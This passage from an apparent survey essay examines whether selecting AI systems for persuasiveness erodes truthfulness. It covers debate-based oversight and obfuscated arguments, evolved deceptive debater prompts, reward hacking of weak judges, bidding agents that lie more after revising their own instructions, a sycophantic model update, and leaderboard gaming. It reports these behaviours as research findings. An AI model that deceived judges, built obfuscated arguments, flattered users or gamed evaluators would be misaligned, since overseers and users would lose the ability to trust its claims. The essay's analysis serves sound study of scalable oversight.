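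In one condition, the language model wrote at least 12 replies at every turn. A reward model trained on 56,283 earlier conversations predicted which reply would be most persuasive, and the program sent that one. This is a single round of selection with persuasiveness as the fitness score. The table compares it with two other changes.

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of accurate claims |
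|---|---|---|
| Choosing the reply with the highest predicted persuasiveness (Llama models) | +2.32 points | −2.22 points |
| Training on 9,270 persuasive conversations (Llama models) | +0.26 points, not significant | +4.89 points |
| Replacing GPT-4o of August 2024 with GPT-4o of March 2025 | +3.50 points | −12.53 points |

The first row meets the condition for a fall because its score predicts only persuasiveness and gives validity no weight, so even a weak negative correlation is enough. Choosing among replies added only about 0.63 points of persuasion for models that their developers had already trained extensively, perhaps because those models' replies differed less from one another.

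The number of factual claims a model made seems to have affected its persuasiveness much more than whether those claims were false. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a Llama model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A prompt to give facts and evidence was the most persuasive of the eight strategies they tried, but it lowered the March 2025 GPT-4o's share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. Models pressed to produce many claims probably run out of true ones and add false ones. If so, the inaccuracy was a by-product of selection for persuasiveness.

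*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with human persuaders. On British policy questions, the models shifted opinion more than every group of human persuaders did.

| Human persuaders | Advantage of AI, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 4.6 |
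| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |

The debaters had voted on which issues to argue and had spent about eight paid hours preparing. In a separate test with real money, AI raised donations to a charity by 21.3% of a £1 bonus, compared with 6.6% for canvassers. The effects on opinion mostly faded. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

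The AI's advantage depended on how much it said. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 factual claims per conversation. When the researchers held it to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%.

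The listeners could barely tell which persuaders made more false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false correlated at only 0.05 with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. In terms of the formula above, the listeners gave validity a weight close to zero. They were ordinary people in a chat of about 14 minutes, with no time to look anything up, so a careful judge with sources at hand might do better.

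### A confident falsehood against a plain truth

Model judges can fail in the same way. In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Agarwal and Khanna (2025) used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. One copy of a language model explained the correct answer neutrally, while another defended a false answer with emotion and no hint of doubt. Neither could reply to the other. A third copy read both arguments in random order, chose the one it considered correct and rated its confidence from 1 to 5.

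Agarwal and Khanna weight the judge's mistakes by its confidence. For example, if a judge gets two questions out of ten wrong with a confidence of 0.9, and eight right with a confidence of 0.6, its ordinary error rate is 20%. The weighted rate is higher, at (2 × 0.9) / (2 × 0.9 + 8 × 0.6), or 27%, because the judge was more confident when it was wrong.

All five models tested as judges sometimes chose the false answer, often with high confidence. They made the fewest confident mistakes when each side was limited to about 90 to 120 words. With shorter answers, the judge may have had too little information. With longer answers, some models made more confident mistakes, but others did not. Most models were also misled more often on questions that were not written as traps than on those that were.

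Agarwal and Khanna show the error rates in charts without giving an overall figure, and the models were small, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The false answer was always written persuasively and the true answer plainly, so the experiment can't separate the effect of style from the difficulty of the question. Two more pairings, one with both answers plain and one with both persuasive, would have done so. Since the researchers imposed the negative correlation between persuasiveness and truth themselves, the results indicate how a judge copes with one, but not whether one would arise naturally.

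### When valid arguments are more persuasive

There are good reasons to expect a positive correlation between persuasiveness and truth. A valid argument has no hidden contradiction for a reader to find, its evidence holds up when checked, and its author doesn't need to avoid inconvenient facts. Co-Scientist's ratings give some support for this, since its higher-rated answers to science questions were more often correct.

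Truth has a smaller advantage in experiments that measure what people come to believe. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), AI persuaded quiz takers more effectively than paid human persuaders did, whether it argued for right or wrong answers. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had language models argue for or against conspiracy theories, with permission to lie. The models moved average belief substantially in both directions, with no consistent advantage for the truth. Participants trusted the AI more when it argued for the conspiracy.

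Truth did better on other measures. Arguing against a conspiracy theory produced more of the large changes in belief than arguing for one, and later corrections could undo the effect of arguing for one. True arguments also had a large positive effect on the mock social media posts that participants wrote, while false arguments had little effect. A fitness score based on large, lasting changes of mind, or on what people are willing to repeat, might therefore favour truth more than one based on average agreement after a single conversation.

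Whether persuasiveness and accuracy rise together also seems to depend on how the candidates differ. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues gave models of different sizes the same chat training, and the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Selecting for persuasiveness among these models would have raised accuracy, because both traits came from greater ability. Accuracy fell when they selected for persuasiveness among replies from the same model, where ability was fixed and the replies differed in other ways, such as how many claims they made.

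This suggests that selection by a judge may work well at first and badly later. As long as some candidates are much more competent than others, the competent ones tend to win, and validity rises with persuasiveness. Once the remaining candidates are about equally competent, the judge is left to select mostly for style and volume. The risk comes sooner when the developer breeds only prompts or arguments and leaves the underlying language model fixed, because the candidates then differ less in ability from the start. None of these experiments tracked validity and persuasiveness separately over many generations, so the turning point is a prediction and its timing is unknown.

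## Does making the competitors argue against each other protect the truth?

In most of the persuasion experiments above, nobody argued against the persuader, so listeners had to notice false claims by themselves. Debate adds an opponent who wins by exposing those claims. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems this way on questions too hard for a human to judge directly.

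### Why a lie should lose

Two systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, and a judge picks the winner. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

In one of Irving and colleagues' examples, the judge has to choose where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. The judge's opinion may change with each reply, so the debate should continue until one side has no further answer. The debaters follow a single line of argument instead of listing every advantage of both places, and each has a reason to steer it towards the other's weakest point.

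Irving and colleagues also proved a theorem about how much this could help a judge. A judge who can only check finished answers can handle NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to verify. With a debate, the same judge can handle PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Alice's answer is right if she has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on until the judge sides with her. In symbols, with *q* for the question and *H* for the judge's verdict:

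∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = 1

Here ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every".

Counting prime numbers shows how this works. There are 168 primes below 1,000, but suppose Alice claims there are 170. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range, and if her two figures add up to 170, at least one of them is false. Bob points to a false one, and Alice has to split that half in two and give a count for each part. After about ten rounds they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can test. For the primes below a billion, the debate would take about thirty rounds.

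The theorem assumes *optimal play*, meaning both debaters always find the best possible statement, however much computing it takes. In the example, Bob has to know which half contains the false count. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and say that only experiments can show whether debate works with real systems and human judges.

"AI Safety via Debate" tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole image and took turns revealing single pixels to a judge, a small neural network. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with six randomly chosen pixels and 88.9% of the time with six pixels chosen by the debaters. The higher figure came from games in which the liar had to name its false digit in advance. When it could change its answer during the game, the judge's accuracy fell to 74.4%. The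 liar also couldn't misreport a pixel, whereas a debater using words can invent evidence.

### False arguments with a flaw nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described what happened when people debated under similar rules. The questions were mostly simple but counterintuitive physics problems, according to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Dishonest debaters found several tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. For example, some debaters used an ambiguous word early on and later chose whichever meaning suited them. For AI debaters, the remedy was to save a copy of the system when it made a statement. The opponent could then question the copy, which would have no information about the debate after that point.

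The researchers had no remedy for a problem they called *obfuscated arguments*. A dishonest debater builds a long argument with a few false steps, without knowing which steps are false. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong but can't find them either.

For example, a quick test can show that a large number isn't prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater can still claim that the number is prime, split the possible factors into ranges, and claim that each range contains none. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false. But to say which one, they would have to find a factor, and for a well-chosen number no known method can do that in a reasonable time.

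Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge in practice, because the judge could learn that finding factors is much harder than testing for them. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart from honest ones. To build one, a debater picks a claim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if their answer is wrong. The debater argues for that claim, uses it to support their answer, and repeats this many times.

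Checking a few steps doesn't help much. If an argument has a thousand steps and one is false, a judge who checks 20 at random has a 2% chance of finding it, so the dishonest argument would pass almost as often as an honest one.

The theorem doesn't rule out such arguments because it assumes optimal players, who could compute where the flaw is, and real debaters can't. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters have enough computing power to verify themselves. Selection makes the problem worse, because once one debater in a population stumbles on an obfuscated argument that wins, the selection rule will copy it.

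### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, responded by changing what the second debater has to do. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, no longer has to find the false one and only states how likely each is to be true. The debate then runs as follows:

1. Alice picks one of the smaller claims and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
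2. She breaks that claim down in turn, and Bob estimates the new parts.
3. They continue until the remaining claim is simple enough for a human to judge.
4. Alice gains in proportion to Bob's errors where she named the right direction, and loses where she named the wrong one.

Suppose Alice makes ten claims, one of which is false, and neither she nor her opponent, Bob, knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one at random and says that 90% is too low, and a human checks the claim. She gains 0.1 if it is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false. On average she gains nothing, so an argument whose flaw neither side can locate no longer gives her an advantage.

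Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover with a suitable argument can win against any estimator. They also prove that an honest estimator can match a dishonest prover on average, using a comparable amount of computing, even when the argument is obfuscated.

A suitable argument has to be *stable*, which means that small doubts about its parts cause only a small doubt about its conclusion. If each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then

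probability that the conclusion changes ≤ *ρ* · ε

for some small number *ρ*. Suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and two-thirds of them do. To reverse the conclusion, a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong, so *ρ* is 4 however many studies there are. But if an argument needs all 1,000 of its steps to hold, *ρ* is 1,000, because a 0.1% chance of error in each step could be enough to break it every time.

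This protection also lets Bob defeat a true argument if it is unstable, by assigning low probabilities to its parts. Long mathematical proofs are often unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept these defeats as errors on the side of safety, because the protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones.

The paper's first version defined stability in a way that caused an error in its main theorem. Three of its authors found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 revision gives the corrected proof. The proof shows that a good estimator exists and that honest answers win once training reaches equilibrium, but it doesn't show that ordinary training would get there. The bound on Bob's work also grows eightfold with every claim added to a step, so Alice can split an argument into only a few parts at a time.

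### Debates before human and model judges

The best-known early experiments had mixed results. Khan and colleagues, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), had language models debate questions about a text that the judge could not see. The debates helped weaker models and people find the right answer, and selecting more persuasive debaters helped further. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), also tried debates without a hidden text, but these did not consistently beat simply asking the judge for an answer. The difference suggests that debate helps mainly when the debaters have information the judge lacks.

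Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, also tested debate without a hidden text, but with newer models. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about little-known developments in science and technology. Each judge first chose the statement they believed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for the two statements in three turns of up to 100 words each, and the judge chose again. The researchers recruited people so that about half started with a false belief about the general topic, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed.

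| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after it |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma-3-4B were statistically significant. People's accuracy hardly changed, from 51.3% to 48.8%, when a single model argued for one of the statements and they could question it.

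The paper's title claims more for human judges than these figures support. The percentages imply a group of about 92 people, which puts their accuracy after the debate between 48% and 68%, so they may have done no better than a coin toss. They also started below 50%, so their accuracy would have risen by about nine points if they had all ignored the debate and guessed. The people who questioned a single model started at about 50%, so guessing would not have raised their accuracy. Combining several people's answers, with more weight for confident ones, gave a stronger result, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

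The models that served as judges probably knew many of the facts from their training, so a debate could add little and might confuse them. Carro and colleagues also told some of these judges to adopt a false belief about the topic. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. These judges may simply have been following the instruction when they answered wrongly.

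Letting the model judges discuss the debate among themselves could also favour the wrong answer. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a lone correct judge gave way to the majority 25.8% of the time, compared with 17.7% for a lone incorrect judge. In panels of different models, the lone correct judge gave way less often than the lone incorrect one (18.7% compared with 25.8%). But those judges also had different personas, so the benefit may not come from the mix of models.

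### Arguing for and against one's own belief

In most of these debates, the researchers assigned the answers. A model that has to defend a false statement may believe it, and then it isn't lying. For *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), Carro, Mester and colleagues therefore measured the models' opinions before the debates. They asked four models about 300 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, repeated each question five times and then reworded it. They kept the 145 questions on which every model gave consistent answers. A smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates.

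All four models won more often when they argued for their own opinion. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lies are harder to defend. Another possible explanation is that the judge shared the debaters' opinions. When the same question was debated repeatedly, the judge chose the same side about 85% of the time, whichever models were arguing. If language models tend to agree on moral questions, a model arguing for its own opinion is usually also arguing for the judge's. These questions have no ground truth, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the winning side was right.

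When a second judge, GPT-5-chat, compared single arguments written by the same model, it rated those against that model's own opinion as clearer and more relevant. Selecting for the quality of single arguments could therefore favour different arguments than selecting for debate wins. When the debaters spoke one after the other, the judge favoured whoever spoke second. Letting both write at once avoids this, but then neither can answer the other until the next round.

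The models could also choose a side after reading a description of a judge who disagreed with them. They often switched to the judge's side, although they rarely changed sides without the description. Debate rules allow both systems to give the same answer, so two debaters that know a judge's prejudice may both defend it.

### DebateQD: breeding debaters for winning or for truth

None of these experiments let debaters evolve over many generations. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) did so in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, using a quality-diversity search system called DebateQD. They ran it with two fitness scores, one for winning and one for helping the judge to be right.

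The population starts with 35 prompts that each tell a language model how to argue. There are five prompts in each of seven families: rationality, social proof, authority, liking, emotional appeal, deception and inept persuasion. The rationality family includes "You use logical deduction to win debates", the authority family includes "You're god", and the deception family includes "You invent data".

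Each question is about a short text that the debaters can read but the judge cannot. One debater defends the correct answer and the other a wrong one, in statements of up to 150 words. Each pair of prompts is compared over four debates, so that each prompt is used to argue for both answers and to speak both first and second.

For the persuasion score, each prompt has an ordinary Elo rating, which rises when the judge prefers its side. For the truth score, two prompts form a team, and their opponent is the question, which has a rating for its difficulty. The team's rating rises if the judge reaches the right answer more often than the Elo formula predicts.

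After each generation, the program removes the lower-rated half of every family except the inept one, and a language model writes replacements based on the survivors. In the inept family, the program removes the better half so that the family stays bad and serves as a control. After 20 generations, Reedi and colleagues tested the 15 top-rated prompts on new questions. They used the same model, Qwen2.5, to debate, to judge and to write new prompts, and repeated the experiment with versions of 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters.

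Selection made the prompts more persuasive. Excluding the inept family, they reached an average rating of 544, compared with 412 when a language model wrote the same number of prompts without selection.

#### The generalisation gap

Reedi and colleagues' main claim is that selecting for persuasion produces reasoning that transfers better to new questions. They measure this by the *generalisation gap*, which is accuracy on the training questions minus accuracy on the test questions. In the comparison most favourable to persuasion, the gap was 13.94 points smaller than under the truth score. The table shows the persuasion gap minus the truth gap for all twelve comparisons, so a negative number favours persuasion.

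| Questions in each set | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −13.9 | −1.8 | −9.7 |
| 5 | −7.4 | −1.9 | +3.7 |
| 10 | −5.8 | −2.4 | −3.0 |
| 100 | −0.6 | +1.6 | −3.2 |

Persuasion had the smaller gap in ten of twelve cases, but the largest differences come from sets of three questions, which are too few to show how a debater will do on other questions. With 100 questions, persuasion's average advantage was 0.7 points.

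A small gap between training and test accuracy is also weak evidence of good reasoning. A debater that leads the judge to the right answer on 60% of both the training and test questions has no gap, while one that scores 85% in training and 78% on the test has a seven-point gap but is better on both. In these experiments, the truth score often produced higher training accuracy, which widens its gap even when the test results are equally good.

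A more basic reason to expect a small gap under persuasion is that the persuasion score never uses the correct answers, so selection cannot fit the prompts to them. Choosing the final 15 prompts at random should also give a gap near zero. Test accuracy is therefore the result to look at, and Reedi and colleagues make the more modest claim that prompts selected for persuasion frequently matched or exceeded the test accuracy of those selected for truth. If that holds for larger sets of questions, the finding is still useful, because selecting for persuasion needs no answer key.

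Besides the fitness score, the two conditions also differ in the instructions for the language model that writes new prompts. Under persuasion, the instructions are to make each prompt as persuasive as possible, while under truth they are to write pairs that make the debate more truth-seeking. Some of the difference in results could therefore come from how the model varies the prompts rather than how the program selects them.

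#### The link between winning and accuracy

Reedi and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.892 between a prompt's persuasion rating and the judge's accuracy on test questions. This is limited evidence that better persuaders help the judge find the truth, because the correlation comes from one run with ten questions and the smallest model, and it includes the inept family.

The inept prompts tell a debater to use incoherent arguments or points that are out of context. Debaters given these prompts lose, and a judge who can't see the text learns little from them, so the prompts score low on both rating and accuracy. A group like this can produce a high correlation by itself. If a seventh of the prompts were eight standard deviations below the rest on both measures, and rating and accuracy were unrelated within each group, the correlation across all the prompts would be about 0.89. This is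 an extreme case, but it shows why the reported correlation needs recalculating without the inept prompts. As it stands, it mainly supports the weaker conclusion that a judge does better with competent arguments than with incompetent ones.

#### The rise of deception

Reedi and colleagues describe an example run with the smallest model and 100 questions. Rational prompts improved fastest and led for most of the 20 generations, but deceptive prompts overtook them in the last two. In samples from the deception family, short instructions such as "You lie" gave way to long ones telling the debater to pose as the leading expert and stress a broad consensus.

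This pattern would be expected if selection by a judge works well at first and badly later, but two generations of one run are weak evidence for that. DebateQD also limits the damage, since the families evolve separately and deceptive prompts can't crowd out rational ones. In an ordinary population, where all the prompts compete for the same places, deceptive prompts with a lasting advantage would spread. Reedi and colleagues write that persuasion "should not be used alone", because it can reward deceptive strategies. They suggest combining it with a truth score where correct answers are available.

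### Training against a critic

Prompts can change only how a fixed model argues. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) instead trained the model's weights, using a judge weaker than the model. The task was competition mathematics, so they could check the judge's verdicts against the correct answers without using those answers in training.

In the ordinary version, a model wrote a solution and the judge, a smaller Gemini model, decided whether the answer was correct. The model's reward was the share of the judge's eight verdicts that were in its favour. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which read the solution and argued against it before the judge decided. If the solver received a reward of 0.75, the critic received 0.25.

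Without a critic, the model soon learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses, and its reward kept rising while its solutions became less accurate. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy held near its peak. That peak was only slightly higher than without a critic, at 74.7% compared with 72.6%. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the higher peak, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

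Some of that stability may come from slower learning. The debate version used a learning rate a quarter as high, and only half of each batch trained the solver, so the solver would take longer to find the judge's weaknesses. But slower learning alone would not explain the higher peak.

The protection also depended on limiting how much the critic could write. In early trials without a limit, its criticisms became much longer and it won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but also kept the critic from fully explaining a subtle mistake. In an experiment that Kenton and colleagues describe as similar, Wells and colleagues (2026) found that solutions became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

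## What happens when AI systems compete for customers and users?

A developer chose the judge and wrote the rules in the debates above, but in an ecosystem customers and other users do the selecting. Few of them are trying to find out whose reasoning is soundest. A client hires the contractor with the best offer, a voter picks a candidate, and a reader clicks on a post.

### Bidding for contracts

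In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had language models compete for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. In one, a clothing brand wants an online shop for at most $5,000 within 14 days. Bidder A, a junior developer, would charge $3,500 but needs 21 days. Bidder B, a senior developer, could finish in 10 days but charges at least $6,500. Each bidder can meet only one of the limits, so each has a reason to lie about the other.

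GPT-4o plays the client, which sees only what the bidders write and picks a winner. GPT-4o also plays an auditor, which checks each statement against the bidder's true costs, skills and deadlines and counts the false ones. The audit doesn't affect the result. Two human experts reviewed 50 sessions and agreed with the client's choice 96% of the time. They mostly agreed with the auditor too.

Six models played bidder A. After a session, each learned whether it had won, analysed why, and rewrote its own instructions. The standard prompt for this step doesn't mention honesty or lying. The table shows the results for agents with no instructions about deception. *Deception density* is the share of a bidder's messages that contain at least one falsehood.

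| Model | Win rate, before and after | Deception density, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.06 → 0.48 | 0.64 → 0.78 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.08 → 0.44 | 0.52 → 0.68 |
| Grok-4 | 0.10 → 0.40 | 0.36 → 0.48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.04 → 0.36 | 0.54 → 0.70 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.02 → 0.32 | 0.44 → 0.56 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.04 → 0.20 | 0.40 → 0.60 |

All six won more contracts and lied in more of their messages. The same happened when the instructions allowed them to misrepresent themselves.

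### Did deception win?

The paper's full title ends "When Agents Evolve, Deception Wins", and Ying and colleagues call deception an *evolutionarily stable strategy*, meaning one that rare newcomers cannot displace once nearly everyone uses it. A researcher could test for this by adding a few honest bidders to a population of deceptive ones and seeing whether the honest ones spread, but Ying and colleagues did not. In their experiment, only bidder A could revise its instructions, and only once, and no agent left copies of itself. The experiment therefore shows how an agent adapts after one session, but not how a population would evolve.

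Deception was also common before any revision, when the agents in the table told at least one lie in 84% to 94% of sessions. GPT-5's average number of false claims per session rose only from 3.46 to 3.92.

The win rates are harder to interpret. When a client has to choose one of two bidders, their win rates should add up to 100%, but at the start bidder A won at most 10% of contracts and bidder B at most 4%. The paper doesn't explain what happened to the rest. These starting figures are identical to the paper's results for contests in which each bidder sends a single proposal. In its longer contests, the two win rates do add up to 100%. If the later figures in the table come from longer contests, some of the increase may be due to the change of format. Even after revision, none of the six won half of its contests, the rate expected if the client chose at random.

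A smaller experiment, with ten scenarios and three models, compared honesty and deception more directly. Ying and colleagues told some agents not to lie, because "being caught will ruin your reputation", and told others to win at all costs. Both approaches could succeed, as Gemini won every contest with the honest guidance and Kimi won 90% with the deceptive guidance.

But agents with honest guidance still lied in about 40% of their messages. With this guidance, Gemini and Kimi made 5.3 to 5.4 false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 for agents with neutral guidance. Ying and colleagues take the higher count as a sign that honesty requires more rhetorical effort, but they define it as a count of false claims.

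The researchers then tested strategies evolved in one scenario in nine others. Gemini's and Qwen's deceptive strategies won every time, while Qwen's honest one won 67% of the time and unrevised agents won 11% to 22%. This is probably because a deceptive bidder can promise to meet any client's requirements, while an honest bidder is limited to what it can offer. Such promises are more valuable here because the client is instructed to consider whether a bidder explicitly promised to meet the requirements. With only nine new scenarios, this is limited evidence that deceptive strategies transfer better, and it applies to clients who cannot check anything.

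### Competing for sales, votes and attention

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) comes closer to selection because the audience's choices determined what the models learned. Two small open models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. Each model wrote two versions of every message. GPT-4o-mini played twenty readers with different personalities, who each chose between the two. Training then made the model more likely to write like the version most readers chose. In the variant of the method reported below, the models also learned to predict the readers' comments.

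The trained models then competed with their untrained versions on new products, candidates and stories. The gain in the table is the trained model's win rate minus 50%. GPT-4o checked the messages for false claims.

| Task | Model | Gain in win rate | Messages with false claims, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | +0.5 points | 0.91% → 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | +5.9 points | 2.28% → 2.60% |
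| Elections | Qwen | +3.0 points | 5.70% → 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | +4.9 points | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | +7.5 points | 1.66% → 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | +2.4 points | 7.78% → 5.53% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, although the models were told to stay truthful. One pitch said a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. One post raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

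Most of the increases are small in absolute terms. Qwen, for example, produced about four more false sales pitches out of 1,024. Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate. The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look more consistent than it was, because it pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increase in election falsehoods.

The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers described by age, income and education instead of personality. The trained models again won more often, but election falsehoods did not increase on average. Populist language, such as attacks on the "radical progressive left", increased with both audiences and both models, so it seems to have been a more dependable way to win votes than inventing facts.

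People responded much as the simulated customers did, preferring the trained model's version in 56.2% of 925 comparisons of Llama's sales pitches. Like the listeners in the persuasion experiments above, they reacted to the message alone. El and Zou point out that real users can draw on outside knowledge and may punish invented claims. El and Zou also warn of a "race to the bottom", but their experiment doesn't simulate one, since each model trained alone and no rival responded to its changes.

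### Users who copy more successful users

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated an evolving population in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. Each of 512 simulated users had an AI assistant based on a small Claude, Gemini or GPT model, and told it to act either selfishly or for the good of the group. The models wrote their strategies in advance as short programs, which then played three games.

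In the simplest game, each player has one point per round and can keep it or put it into a common pot. The pot doubles and is shared equally among all *n* players. If *c* players contribute, each player's payoff is

2*c*/*n* + (1 if the player kept its point)

Each player gets 2 points if everyone contributes and 1 if nobody does. But a contributor gives up one point and gets back only 2/*n* of it, where *n* is the size of the group, which is half a point in a group of four and 0.03 points in a group of 64. In the other two games, the players have to prevent a shared disaster or harvest a common resource without exhausting it.

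After playing several games, each user compares payoffs with one randomly chosen user and may copy that user's choice of model and instruction. The chance of copying is

1 / (1 + e^(−(other's payoff − own payoff)))

with payoffs scaled to run from 0 to 1. A user copies an equally successful peer half the time, and even the largest possible difference raises this only to 73%. Now and then a user switches at random. This setup meets all of Lewontin's conditions for evolution.

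The table shows the populations after 2,000 generations, averaged over 100 runs. Welfare is 0% for the worst total payoff the group could get and 100% for the best.

| Game | Groups of 4: cooperative users | Groups of 4: welfare | Groups of 64: cooperative users | Groups of 64: welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common pot | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Shared disaster | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

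In the large groups, selfish instructions took over and the groups lost most of the possible welfare. Cooperation survived better in groups of four, at least in two of the games. Willis and colleagues suggest that some small groups happened to consist entirely of cooperators, who did so well that others copied them. In the common-pot game, the payoffs also matter, because a player who contributes loses a net 0.5 points in a group of four but 0.97 in a group of 64.

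Users in this simulation tend to switch to assistants that serve them better individually, but as a group they end up worse off. A product can therefore satisfy its user without being good for anyone else. The study measures selfishness but not dishonesty, because the assistants cannot talk to one another. The assistants also have no reputations, and the users have no habits and can switch freely. Willis and colleagues present the results as a sign of risk, not a forecast.

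### Leaderboards as selection

Public leaderboards are a real example of selection by users. On Chatbot Arena, which started in 2023, a visitor asks a question, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into Elo-style ratings. A high rating brings a model attention, and ratings can also help a developer decide which version of a model to release.

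*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analyzes data on about two million of these contests. It reports that some companies tested many versions of a model privately and published the score of only one. This is best-of-*n* selection with the public as judge. Meta tested 27 versions in the lead-up to releasing Llama 4.

How much a company gains from this is in dispute. The gain in Singh and colleagues' simulation is unclear, because their paper gives it as about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for twenty versions in another. LMArena, which operates the site, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the size of the simulated gain depends on an arbitrary assumption, and put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. By the Elo formula, a 100-point lead means winning 64% of contests, and an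 11-point lead 51.6%.

Some of the gain is luck. When Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model, the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, a difference within the margin of error. LMArena is right that the part due to luck fades as new votes come in. It also promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes.

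The rest of the gain lasts, because some versions really do appeal more to voters. Two different versions of another model scored 1,059 and 1,097, although their margins of error overlap. LMArena thinks it is good that testing helps companies find their best models. The software developer Simon Willison objected to an earlier reply from the site, arguing that companies have a strong incentive to game the ratings if they can submit dozens of models and publish only the winner.

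Whether the lasting part is an improvement depends on what the votes measure. Surge AI, a company that sells human-labelled data, checked 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them, though its count has not been independently checked. The company says voters prefer answers that look impressive, and describes a version of Llama 4 that answered "what time is it?" with bullet points, bold text and emojis.

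Singh and colleagues offer better evidence from a training experiment. When they raised Chatbot Arena's share of a model's training data from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of similar questions judged by a model, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it gained little on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard is not the live leaderboard and uses no human votes. This is a fair objection to using the result to predict ratings, but it does not explain why the model improved so little on other tasks. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they disclose this in the paper.

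### The flattering GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

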